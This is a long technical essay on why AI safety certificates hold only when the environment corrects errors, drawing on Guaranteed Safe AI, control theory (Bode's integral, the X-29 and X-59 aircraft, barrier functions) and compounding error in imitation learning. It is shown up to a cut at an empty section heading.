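# AI safety guarantees that hold only in a self-correcting environment

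## What a safety certificate promises and what it assumes

A safety certificate is a proof, a statistical bound or a structured argument that a system will stay safe under stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry has used one form of certificate since 1965. AI developers now want certificates of their own.

Every such certificate guarantees that the system keeps property G if the environment meets condition A. The environment means everything the system acts on or gets input from, including machines, markets, users and supervisors. G is the promise, and A is the assumption, which readers tend to skip. For a robot arm, G might be that the arm never enters the space where a person is standing, and A might be that the camera is clean and the person walks at a normal speed.

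A carton of milk comes with the same kind of promise, that the milk will keep until Friday if it stays below 5 °C. If someone leaves the carton in a hot car all afternoon, the printed statement is still true, because any "if A, then G" is true when A is false. But it no longer gives any information about this milk, which may be sour or still good, so someone has to smell it to find out.

An AI system's actions can change whether its certificate's assumption A holds. The system follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Each action changes the environment, and the system uses what it then observes to choose the next action. This cycle is a feedback loop, and the number of steps over which the system acts is its horizon. For example, a trading program that sells shares lowers the price it will read a moment later. If its certificate assumes that prices move independently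 of its orders, the program undermines that assumption every time it trades.

### Proofs, bounds and safety cases

A formal proof derives G from a mathematical description, by logical steps that a computer can check. The proof represents the environment with a world model, a set of equations or rules for how the surroundings respond to what the system does. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what such a proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, simplifications, and a match between the formal object and the system that people run. That match is easy to overlook. In *Formally Verified Code*, Bowne and Spindler (2026) describe lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had proved correct with the proof checker Lean. Someone then used Anthropic's model Claude to test the program on a large number of inputs, and found two bugs in 105 million runs. Both bugs were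 outside the code that the proof covered, so the proof was still valid.

A statistical bound relies on a sample of test results instead of a world model. Suppose a driverless car has a fixed chance p of crashing in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of a million miles without a crash is then (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is 5% when p is about three in a million. A developer whose car has driven a million miles without a crash can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that it crashes at most about three times per million miles. This assumes that the risk stays fixed and independent across miles, so future miles have to resemble the test miles. The bound can fail if other drivers react to the car, for example by learning that it always gives way and cutting in front of it, because the test miles would no longer represent the conditions it drives in.

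The strength of a guarantee also depends on how many steps it covers. If the chance of harm in any one step is at most ε, whatever happened in the steps before, the chance of getting through n steps unharmed is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee is 99% for ten steps, 90% for a hundred and 37% for a thousand. This calculation assumes that the bound still holds after a bad step, when the system may be in a situation that nobody tested.

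A safety case is looser, a written argument backed by many kinds of evidence. Feakins and colleagues quote a standard definition, which requires the argument to show that a system "is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The safety case describes that environment in ordinary prose, which is easy to write but also easy to leave vague. Formal proofs can serve as evidence inside a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) advises engineers to judge such proofs by whether their assumptions can be traced, as well as by whether the logic is sound.

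Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries, where it follows a system from first design to decommissioning and engineers revise it as they learn more. The safety cases proposed for the most capable AI models mostly cover the moment of release, and often rest on testers having found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. Their criticism matters for condition A because an argument fixed at release can describe only the environment as it was on that day. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends that a safety claim state the domain, the threat condition, the horizon and the version of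 the system under test, though few claims about AI products include all four.

### The bowl and the dome

Some environments correct errors, while others amplify them. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, and friction makes each swing smaller than the last. The same nudge sends a ball on top of a dome rolling away, speeding up as it goes.

The error gain is the factor by which one pass round the feedback loop multiplies an existing error. A gain of 2, for example, doubles the error on every pass. An environment is self-correcting if its error gain is below 1, so that errors die out, or if somebody can repair the damage before it matters. It is amplifying if the gain is above 1, so that small errors grow into large ones.

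A ball balanced exactly on top of the dome stays put until something nudges it, just as a ball at the bottom of the bowl does. A test without nudges therefore cannot distinguish the dome from the bowl, and a certificate based on that test cannot either.

Much of the work on AI safety assumes a self-correcting environment, usually without saying so. The assumption takes several forms, each of which rules out one way an error could grow. One is stable dynamics, meaning that the machine or process under control tends to settle down, so a controller's small errors shrink. Another is that mistakes are repairable, because someone can restore the deleted file or refund the payment before lasting harm follows. Many guarantees also assume honest users, who do not search for the one request in a million that breaks the system. Others assume that a system that stops and asks for a person will get one.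 A great many assume that people affected by the system, such as drivers, borrowers and traders, will go on behaving as they did before it was introduced.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes putting certificates at the centre of AI safety. AI systems would come with quantitative guarantees built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification sets out which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

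On an electricity grid, for instance, an AI system might propose a schedule for the power stations. The world model would describe how the grid's frequency responds to supply and demand, and the specification would require the frequency to stay within a narrow band. The schedule would go into force only if the verifier had a proof that it would keep the frequency within that band. The certificate's condition A is that the real grid behaves in one of the ways the world model allows.

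In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected that this moves the problem rather than solving it. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library with about a million users and favours verification as one method among several. But a developer with a proof still has to convince everyone else that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather that effort went directly into asking what could go wrong. The talk discussed an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, so nobody can write down the model such a proof would need. The talk added that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools.

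Other critics argue from what engineers have proved so far. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would run as designed. The proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. These critics expect guarantees about AI to be similarly limited, covering at best rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. They add that even a perfect model would need data on the starting state of whatever it describes, and that nobody can collect such data for a human body or brain.

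The specification is also a weak point. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a mathematical statement of what counts as acceptable, but people mostly say what they want in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of software agents, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal statements is usually grammatical but often gets the meaning wrong. A proof built on a mistranslation gives false assurance because it establishes the wrong G.

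Advocates of the programme respond to the objection about the size of language models by saying that nobody needs to verify the model's insides, since the proof concerns what the model proposes to do. This seems right, and it answers the objection for Guaranteed Safe AI. They also say that a world model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that nothing will boil. Similarly, a check on synthetic DNA need not simulate a human body. It could reject every sequence unless it is clear that none of the proteins the sequence encodes might help a virus enter a human cell, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies.

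Advocates also shorten the period a guarantee must cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds. More generally, advocates argue that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one the assumptions are at least written down.

That defence is fair, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. A vague model is safe to use only if the truth lies inside its range and somebody knows that it does. For temperatures, physics provides that knowledge. No comparable science exists for people who change their behaviour in response to the system. The advocates more or less concede this, since they recommend the method for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, but not for chatbots or for problems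 that depend on what individual people do. The two sides are closer than the word "guaranteed" suggests. They disagree about how much of the important work lies inside those limits.

Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, wanted to show that proofs can be useful on real roads. Engineers would take Newtonian physics as an assumption and verify that, if it is correct, the car will not crash in a given situation. The argument relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for what a car must do to avoid causing accidents. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that other drivers obey the law and that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot dodge. It covers only accidents that the car causes, so a careless driver may still hit it. One can always make a certificate easier to prove by adding assumptions to A or removing something from the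 guarantee G, and this certificate both assumes lawful drivers and excludes the accidents that others cause.

One commenter objected that real pedestrians do not follow the rules and that real roads are slippery. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a system would have to measure perfectly what it does not know. He suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" ("modulo" here means "setting aside") and measuring progress by how much researchers reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed the title of the post.

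### The programme in 2025 and 2026

"Guaranteed safety by design" is still a research topic in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which notes that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to build. The largest practical effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and directed. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it. The programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems such as energy networks behind a mathematical gatekeeper, but it has since changed direction.

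In November 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised machine learning for the purpose. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false, which removed much of the case for demonstrating a safer way to give people access. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

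In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now funds tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, starting with cybersecurity. It still plans to turn to energy grids and other physical systems later, although it is due to end in 2027.

Others have also moved towards software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI models could write code and prove it correct in 82% of test cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and in 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, announced a talk on a benchmark for the same skill that includes more than 7,000 problems in Lean alone.

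The move makes sense because software needs the smallest world model. A proof about a program needs an account of the programming language and the processor, and neither changes its behaviour in response to the program. The critics' main concern was whether the model matches the world, and writing proofs faster doesn't by itself improve that match. If anything, it makes the match more important. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* call is for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system to see whether it holds.

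## How errors grow in feedback loops, and the limits on controlling unstable systems

A proof about an aircraft or a power grid, unlike a proof about software, has to account for how the surroundings react. Control engineers studied this problem long before anyone wanted to certify an AI system. They call the physical system under control the plant, and they can calculate how fast it enlarges an error and what a controller needs to stop that growth.

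### The error recurrence

Suppose a system makes a fresh error of at most d in each step, and its environment multiplies the existing error by the error gain a. In the worst case, when all the fresh errors push in the same direction,

next error = a × current error + d.

If the error starts at zero, it is d after one step, ad + d after two, and d(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) after n. This sum equals d(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1) if a is not 1, and nd if it is.

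Suppose a car drifts up to a centimetre sideways in each step, so that d is 0.01 metres. If a is 0.9, after 100 steps the car can be about 0.1 metres from the middle of its lane. It can never be further away than that, because for a below 1 the sum cannot exceed d/(1 − a). If a is 1, the car can be 1 metre away after 100 steps and can keep drifting. If a is 1.1, the formula gives about 1,378 metres. A real car could leave the road long before then, since it can be a metre off course after 26 steps.

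The steering is equally accurate in all three cases, so a bound on d limits the long-run error only if a is below 1. When a is above 1, better accuracy helps little. At a gain of 1.1, cutting d to a tenth delays any given error by only about 24 steps, because 1.1²⁴ is roughly 10. Lowering the gain to 1.05 helps far more, reducing the error after 100 steps from 1,378 metres to 26.

These are worst cases. If new errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 100 steps is about 0.02 metres for a gain of 0.9, 0.1 metres for a gain of 1, and 300 metres for a gain of 1.1. A gain just below 1 can still allow large errors. At 0.999, the car is mathematically stable but may drift 10 metres from its lane.

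Many tests of AI systems present unrelated cases and count the mistakes. Such a test measures d, but it cannot measure the gain a, because no mistake can affect the next case. Yet a gain above 1 can occur almost anywhere, for example in a market where each forced sale triggers a larger one.

A controller can lower the gain. If the plant alone has a gain of 1.1, and the controller pushes back by 0.3 times the error it measures, the two together have a gain of 0.8 and the car stays within 0.05 metres. For nonlinear systems, engineers call the corresponding bound input-to-state stability. Controllers let people safely run machines that are unstable by themselves, but the guarantee then depends on the controller, which has to keep running, push hard enough, react fast enough and get enough information.

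### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Real plants have many variables, and their gain changes from one state to another, so a single number a rarely describes them. Engineers instead look for a function of the plant's state, such as a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. For the ball in the bowl, V can be the ball's energy, with a small correction for the instants when the ball stops partway up the side. If V keeps falling towards zero, the ball must come to rest at the bottom, and engineers can show this without solving the equations of motion.

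When a controller acts on the plant, it is enough that in every state some permitted action makes V fall at a rate of at least γ(V), where γ is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. A controller that always picks such an action will bring the plant to its target.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes reaching a target from staying safe on the way, since a car can hit a gatepost and still reach its parking space. It uses a separate function, h, for safety, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a system starting inside the region never leaves if and only if h is not falling anywhere on the edge. Barrier certificates, introduced in the 2000s, use the same idea to separate a system's starting states from its unsafe ones.

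A control barrier function extends the condition to the whole safe region. In every state, some permitted action must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is again an increasing function that is zero at zero. Let h be the distance in metres between a robot and a wall, and let α(h) equal h. The robot may then approach at up to 10 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at no more than 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, so it never touches the wall. Software can apply this rule as a filter, which takes another controller's proposed command and makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. The other controller needs no proof of its own, which makes the filter a small working version of the gatekeeper that Guaranteed Safe AI proposes.

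The difficult requirement is that some permitted action must keep the system within its safety limit. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives a simple example in which this fails. A quantity x changes at the rate x + u, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1, and the safety limit is x ≤ 2. At x = 2, even u = −1 leaves x growing at a rate of 1, so no controller can stop x from passing the limit. An engineer can certify only the smaller region x ≤ 1, because at x = 1 setting u = −1 exactly cancels the growth.

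States between 1 and 2 are dangerous because nothing looks wrong in them. If time is in seconds and the controller applies full force from x = 1.01 onwards, x will still cross the limit of 2 after 4.6 seconds. An alarm at x = 2 would sound some time after recovery had become impossible.

Agrawal and Panagou find the same problem in a model of adaptive cruise control. The car must keep a gap, in metres, of at least 1.8 times its speed in metres per second, and it can brake at up to a quarter of gravitational acceleration. If the car is at the minimum gap and closing on the car ahead at more than about 4.4 metres per second (16 km/h), it will break the rule even under full braking, assuming negligible air resistance. Their method removes states from the safe set until the controller can keep the system within those that remain. It assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion and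 that the controller has exact measurements of the state.

It is harder still to keep a system safe while also bringing it to a target. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that this is not always possible unless the controller can keep the plant inside the safe set and steer it to the target from every state there. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes checking a candidate function as "notoriously challenging", especially for nonlinear systems whose actuators (the motors, brakes or control surfaces that carry out commands) have tight limits.

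The certified region is therefore part of the certificate's condition A. The plant has to start inside it, and no disturbance may push it out. Ames and colleagues point out that a controller built on their condition also pulls the plant back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside, but the controller can do this only within the actuators' limits.

### The Bode sensitivity integral

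A strong controller may still be too slow. Feedback reduces some disturbances and enlarges others, depending on how fast they fluctuate. The sensitivity |S(jω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance oscillating at ω radians per second. At a sensitivity of 0.1, feedback removes nine-tenths of the effect, and at a sensitivity of 2, feedback doubles the effect.

The American engineer Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s that improvements at some frequencies have to come with deterioration at others. The version for unstable plants is

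∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × Σ Re(pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the unstable poles, meaning the rates at which the uncontrolled plant runs away. A plant with a single real pole p multiplies an error by e^(pt) in t seconds. In words, the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total. The total is zero for a stable plant and positive for an unstable one, and no choice of controller can change it. The formula assumes a linear plant with one input and one output, a controller that does stabilise it, and a response that dies away fast enough at high frequencies.

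Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the bed down in one place raises it in another. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) derives the constraint for controllers that act in discrete steps, where the unstable poles again determine the total. For a plant with one unstable growth factor a, and a controller that responds with at least one step's delay, the geometric mean of the sensitivity over all frequencies equals a. The controller can shift the amplification of disturbances between frequencies, but its average stays equal to the plant's error gain.

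### The X-29

In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Honeywell engineer Gunter Stein used the integral to explain to other control engineers why several teams had struggled to design a controller for one aircraft. He worried that their design software made physical limits hard to see. The published version (Stein, 2003) compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch. Lowering the logarithm of the sensitivity at some frequencies raises it at others, just as dirt dug from a ditch piles up somewhere else.

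The aircraft was the X-29, a research plane with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers chose this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance it, which adds weight and works against the lift. The X-29 was only mildly unstable at supersonic speeds, but at some subsonic speeds its unstable pole reached 6 radians per second, so an error doubled in 0.12 seconds. Stein likens flying it without automatic help to balancing a stick one foot long.

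Stein points out that real hardware follows its equations only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth Ωa. Above that, engineers can make sure that the response dies away but cannot shape it precisely. Almost all the digging and piling therefore has to happen below Ωa, so a designer cannot make the mound unnoticeable by spreading it thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies, as the theory alone would allow.

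Stein then assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω1, the highest frequency at which the aircraft has to perform well, stays at a peak M up to Ωa, and equals 1 beyond. Putting this shape into the integral gives

Ω1(ln M − 1) + (Ωa − Ω1) ln M = πp,

and therefore M = exp[(πp + Ω1)/Ωa].

For the X-29, p was 6, Ω1 was 3 and Ωa was 40, all in radians per second, so the lowest possible peak was about 1.73. Doubling p would raise it to about 2.8. A stable plant with the same hardware could have a peak as low as 1.08.

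The peak also determines how much error in the engineers' model the design is guaranteed to tolerate. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop tolerates before it becomes unstable, expressed as an angle within one cycle of oscillation. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength can differ from the design before it becomes unstable. American military specifications called for a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two. A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees, and the best Stein could get from a realistic version of the design was 35 degrees.

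The design teams had argued heatedly before accepting that this limit was real. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement, and it completed its test programme without incident. Learned controllers face such limits too. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) argues this in theory, and *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) found it in experiments with a pole balanced on a cart.

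### NASA's reassessment and the X-59

In 2025 NASA published Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, which compares Stein's calculation with detailed models of the X-29 in order to apply the method to a new unstable aircraft, the X-59. Grauer accepts 40 radians per second as the available bandwidth but disputes Stein's explanation for it. Stein attributed the limit to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer. In NASA's records, however, the first bending frequencies are about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough.

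According to Grauer, the limit came mainly from the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second, and from how the control software compensated for them. The basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. Sensors and filters reduced it to 16, and a software correction that anticipates the motion raised it to 40. Stein had treated this bandwidth, Ωa, as a property of the hardware, fixed before anyone designs a controller, but here it also depended on the software. An engineer who had started from the actuator's 20 radians per second would have predicted a peak of 3 and might have given up on making the aircraft flyable.

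Grauer also lists the margins of the X-29 models at three flight conditions, for both the main digital control system and the analogue backup.

| Flight condition | Control system | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak sensitivity | Smaller gain margin (dB) | Phase margin (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | Digital | 1.51 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 49.2 |
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | Analogue | 1.52 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 45.6 |
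| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | Digital | 2.86 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 45.0 |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | Analogue | 3.05 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 39.2 |
| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | Digital | 5.12 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | Analogue | 5.18 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 35.4 |

An unstable aircraft has two gain margins, because either too weak or too strong a control response can make the closed loop unstable, and the table gives the smaller margin. Robustness falls as the pole grows, as Stein predicted, but his formula doesn't give the right amounts. For the digital system at Mach 0.9, the formula with its original bandwidths gives a peak of 1.6, while the detailed model gives 2.7. The discrepancy comes from the simplified shape and the estimate of Ωa. The integral itself is correct, since Grauer computed it numerically for one of the models and got the predicted total to four decimal places.

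NASA designed the X-59 to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a boom. Its fastest unstable pole is about 3.1 radians per second, half that of the X-29. But it is not much easier to control, because its long, thin body starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, which is also about half the X-29's figure. Stein's formula was too optimistic for this aircraft as well when Grauer estimated the available bandwidth from the hardware. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design work, where engineers should still rely on detailed models and simulations.

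The X-59 also needed an exception to the standard margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees. In the talk *X-59*, Brandon (2024), the aircraft's chief engineer at NASA, reports that the early design mostly met them, but the margins shrank as engineers added more realistic structures, sensors, actuators and delays to the model. NASA lowered the requirement to 4.5 dB and 34 degrees. One argument for this was that the standard margins allow for wear over an aircraft's whole service life as well as modelling error, whereas the X-59 is a research aircraft.

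A smaller margin tightens the certificate's condition A, because the real aircraft has to match the model more closely. A gain margin of 4.5 dB allows the loop to be about 1.7 times as strong as intended, instead of twice as strong. NASA compensated by checking the condition in flight. Engineers on the ground would watch the stability margins in real time, and testing could continue only while the margins stayed above 3 dB and 22.5 degrees.

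The team also simulated the aircraft many times with randomly varied errors in the model, and required the probability of instability to be below 5 in 100,000. Brandon reports that this probability did not correlate with the gain and phase margins. If so, relaxing the margins may have reduced safety only slightly, and meeting them would not have shown much about safety. The simulation results also depend on the assumed error ranges, some of which came from wind-tunnel tests and others from the engineers' experience.

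NASA's X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025. *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (Hatfield, 2026) reported its first supersonic flight on 5 June 2026. By the end of October 2026, the aircraft had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026).

### Actuator limits and accidents

Bode's integral assumes that control surfaces move as far and as fast as the controller commands. Real surfaces saturate when they reach their maximum angle or speed, and the feedback loop then no longer behaves as designed. Stein concludes that any system with an unstable part is stable only locally, within the region from which its limited actuators can recover. In a simulation of the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move, small commands made the aircraft overshoot and settle.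 A slightly larger command saturated the controls, and the aircraft diverged.

Saab's Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 during one of its first test flights. Investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators, and engineers redesigned the control software. A second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, and only the next redesign succeeded. A prototype of the American F-22 narrowly avoided a similar crash in 1992.

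Redesigning the controller can only partly solve the problem. A limit on actuator speed affects large, fast movements most, so it lowers the available bandwidth just when the aircraft needs it, and a controller that allows for this has to accept worse performance. The problem can also start without a pilot's command. *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* (Skogestad, Havre and Larsson, 2002) shows that measurement noise or outside disturbances can require more than the actuators can deliver, and stabilisation may then be impossible.

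The controller of an unstable plant also has to keep running. Stein puts the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment at one per 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, so aircraft carry several copies that vote on each command. With three copies, the system can survive one failure. But the copies read slightly different sensors, and some control software adds up its inputs over time. The difference between two such copies behaves like the recurrence with a gain of 1 and random errors, so it will eventually exceed any threshold for agreement. Engineers can make the copies share their data, but voting will not detect a design mistake common to all of them. The X-29 therefore carried three simpler analogue backups in addition to its three digital channels.

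Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Other effects outweighed this at normal power, so the reactor was stable at full power but unstable when nearly idle. Written rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but no reliable hardware enforced them. On the night of the accident, the reactor was running at 200 megawatts with nearly all its control rods withdrawn, and the operators had switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. When steam began to build up, the controller inserted every available bank of rods at full speed, but the power still rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

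The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, reports that its safety advisers came to put less emphasis on Chernobyl's operators and more on the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. Stein's account, which blames too little control, too late, and operators who did not respect the instability, is out of date. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident* models the "positive scram", in which inserting the rods for an emergency shutdown added to the reaction. Stability margins don't protect against this, because they allow for control that is too weak or too late but not for control that acts in the wrong direction.

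### The data-rate theorem

A controller needs information about an error to correct it. Under the data-rate theorem, feedback can stabilise a linear plant only if it carries more bits per step than the sum of log₂|λ| over the plant's unstable growth factors λ. These are the factors above 1 by which errors grow in each independent direction. If the only growing error grows eightfold per step, the feedback must carry more than three bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits several groups with proving versions of the theorem under different assumptions.

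The reason is simple for one variable. Suppose the error is known to lie in an interval of width w. One step later, the plant has stretched that interval to width aw. A message with M possible values can identify which of M pieces of the interval contains the error, so the uncertainty shrinks only if M is greater than a.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the number of distinct signals the controller needs at each step is the smallest whole number above the gain a, even when the fresh errors have no fixed maximum. One bit per step is therefore enough for any gain of at least 1 but less than 2. When the fresh errors never exceed d, the controller starts out knowing that the error lies between −C and C, learns only whether it is positive or negative, and pushes back by aC/2. The next error then lies within aC/2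 + d. This is the same recurrence with a/2 in place of a, so the bound settles at d/(1 − a/2). The car that ended up more than a kilometre off course, with a at 1.1 and d at 0.01 metres, now stays within about 2 centimetres.

If the shocks have no maximum size, a single large one can push the error outside the interval the controller is tracking. Kostina and colleagues' controller checks for this on a schedule and, if the error is outside the interval, searches ever wider intervals until it finds it. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average size of the error, not the largest. It also assumes that the controller can apply unlimited force. Real actuators can't, so when the gain is above 1, a shock too large to undo will eventually come.

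Lack of information rarely limits the control of an aircraft. Stabilizing a pole of 6 radians per second requires about 9 bits per second, and the X-29's sensors supplied far more. The theorem matters more when feedback is scarce or unreliable. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends it to noisy channels and finds that each unstable growth factor needs its own reliable stream of messages.

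Infrequent feedback is a problem even when each message is long. If an error doubles every hour and the controller gets one report a day, each report needs at least 24 bits. That is only about three letters of text, but the error grows by a factor of nearly 17 million between reports, and the actuators have to be strong enough to reverse that growth.

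## Controllers that learn by imitation

Stein and Grauer could calculate the X-29's limits because engineers had equations for how the aircraft moves. Many robots now run on controllers that nobody derived from equations. In imitation learning, an expert (often a person steering the robot by remote control) performs a task many times. An algorithm then fits a policy to the recorded states and actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded state.

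Developers can easily measure a policy's error on the expert's data, meaning how far its actions differ from the expert's in states the expert visited. A certificate has to limit the execution error, meaning how much worse the robot performs under the policy than under the expert. The execution error can be far larger because a slightly wrong action takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, where the policy had fewer examples to learn from, so its next action may be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. It follows the same recurrence as the drifting car's error, but the error gain now depends on the learned policy as well as the plant, and nobody knows the gain until the robot runs.

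### Discrete actions

The early theory dealt with discrete actions, such as moves in a board game, and found that errors grow fairly slowly. Suppose the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step, and each step is worth at most one point. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and scores nothing afterwards. On average, about half the horizon H remains at that point, so the expected loss is roughly εH²/2. If ε is one in a thousand, that is 5 points over 100 steps and 20 points over 200. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur even in a task with only three states. Collecting four times as many demonstrations can offset a doubled horizon.

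*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a bound that, in some settings, does not depend on the horizon, the length of the run. The method trains the policy with logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner chooses among N candidate policies that include the expert's. After n demonstrations, the chance that the learned policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most about ln(N)/n, up to a constant factor. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 1.4% for a run of any length, ignoring the constant. The bound does depend on the horizon if the policy may use a different rule at every step, because the number of candidates then grows with the length of the run. The bound on lost points also grows with the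 horizon if longer runs have more points to lose.

The expert's recorded actions must be reliable too. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if they contain noise, the worst-case error of any method that learns only from recordings grows exponentially with the horizon, H steps. The paper's upper bound contains the factor 1/(1 − η)^(H+2), where η is the noise level. At 5% noise and 100 steps, that factor is about 190.

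### Continuous actions

The results of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both require a policy that usually picks exactly the expert's action. A language model can do this because it picks each word from a fixed list, but a robot arm can't, because its joints can turn by any amount. If the expert turns a joint by 3.1416 degrees and the policy turns it by 3.1415, the difference is harmless, but it counts as a complete mismatch.

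*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given n noiseless examples of a reasonably smooth function can get within about 1/n of the right value, but in the worst case has zero chance of matching it exactly. Rounding every action to a grid makes exact matches possible but adds an error at each step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that this rounding error adds to the error from limited data, and that no method can in general keep the total from growing at least in proportion to the horizon.

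Simchowitz and colleagues studied how fast errors can grow when actions are continuous, the plant may be unstable, and the learner must learn from recordings without knowing the plant's equations. They construct a family of smooth plants, each with an expert who keeps it stable, in which more demonstrations can make a learner's error on the expert's data as small as desired. Yet for every learning method, including those that produce policies with memory or randomness, some plant in the family multiplies that error over H steps by a factor proportional to 2^H, up to a fixed ceiling. Halving the error on the expert's data therefore gains only one more step before the error reaches that ceiling.

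The proof needs a plant with many state variables, about 43 for a horizon of 100 steps, but a robot or an aircraft with flexible parts can easily have that many. In some very small systems, a clever policy can avoid the problem.

### Stable plants and learned controllers

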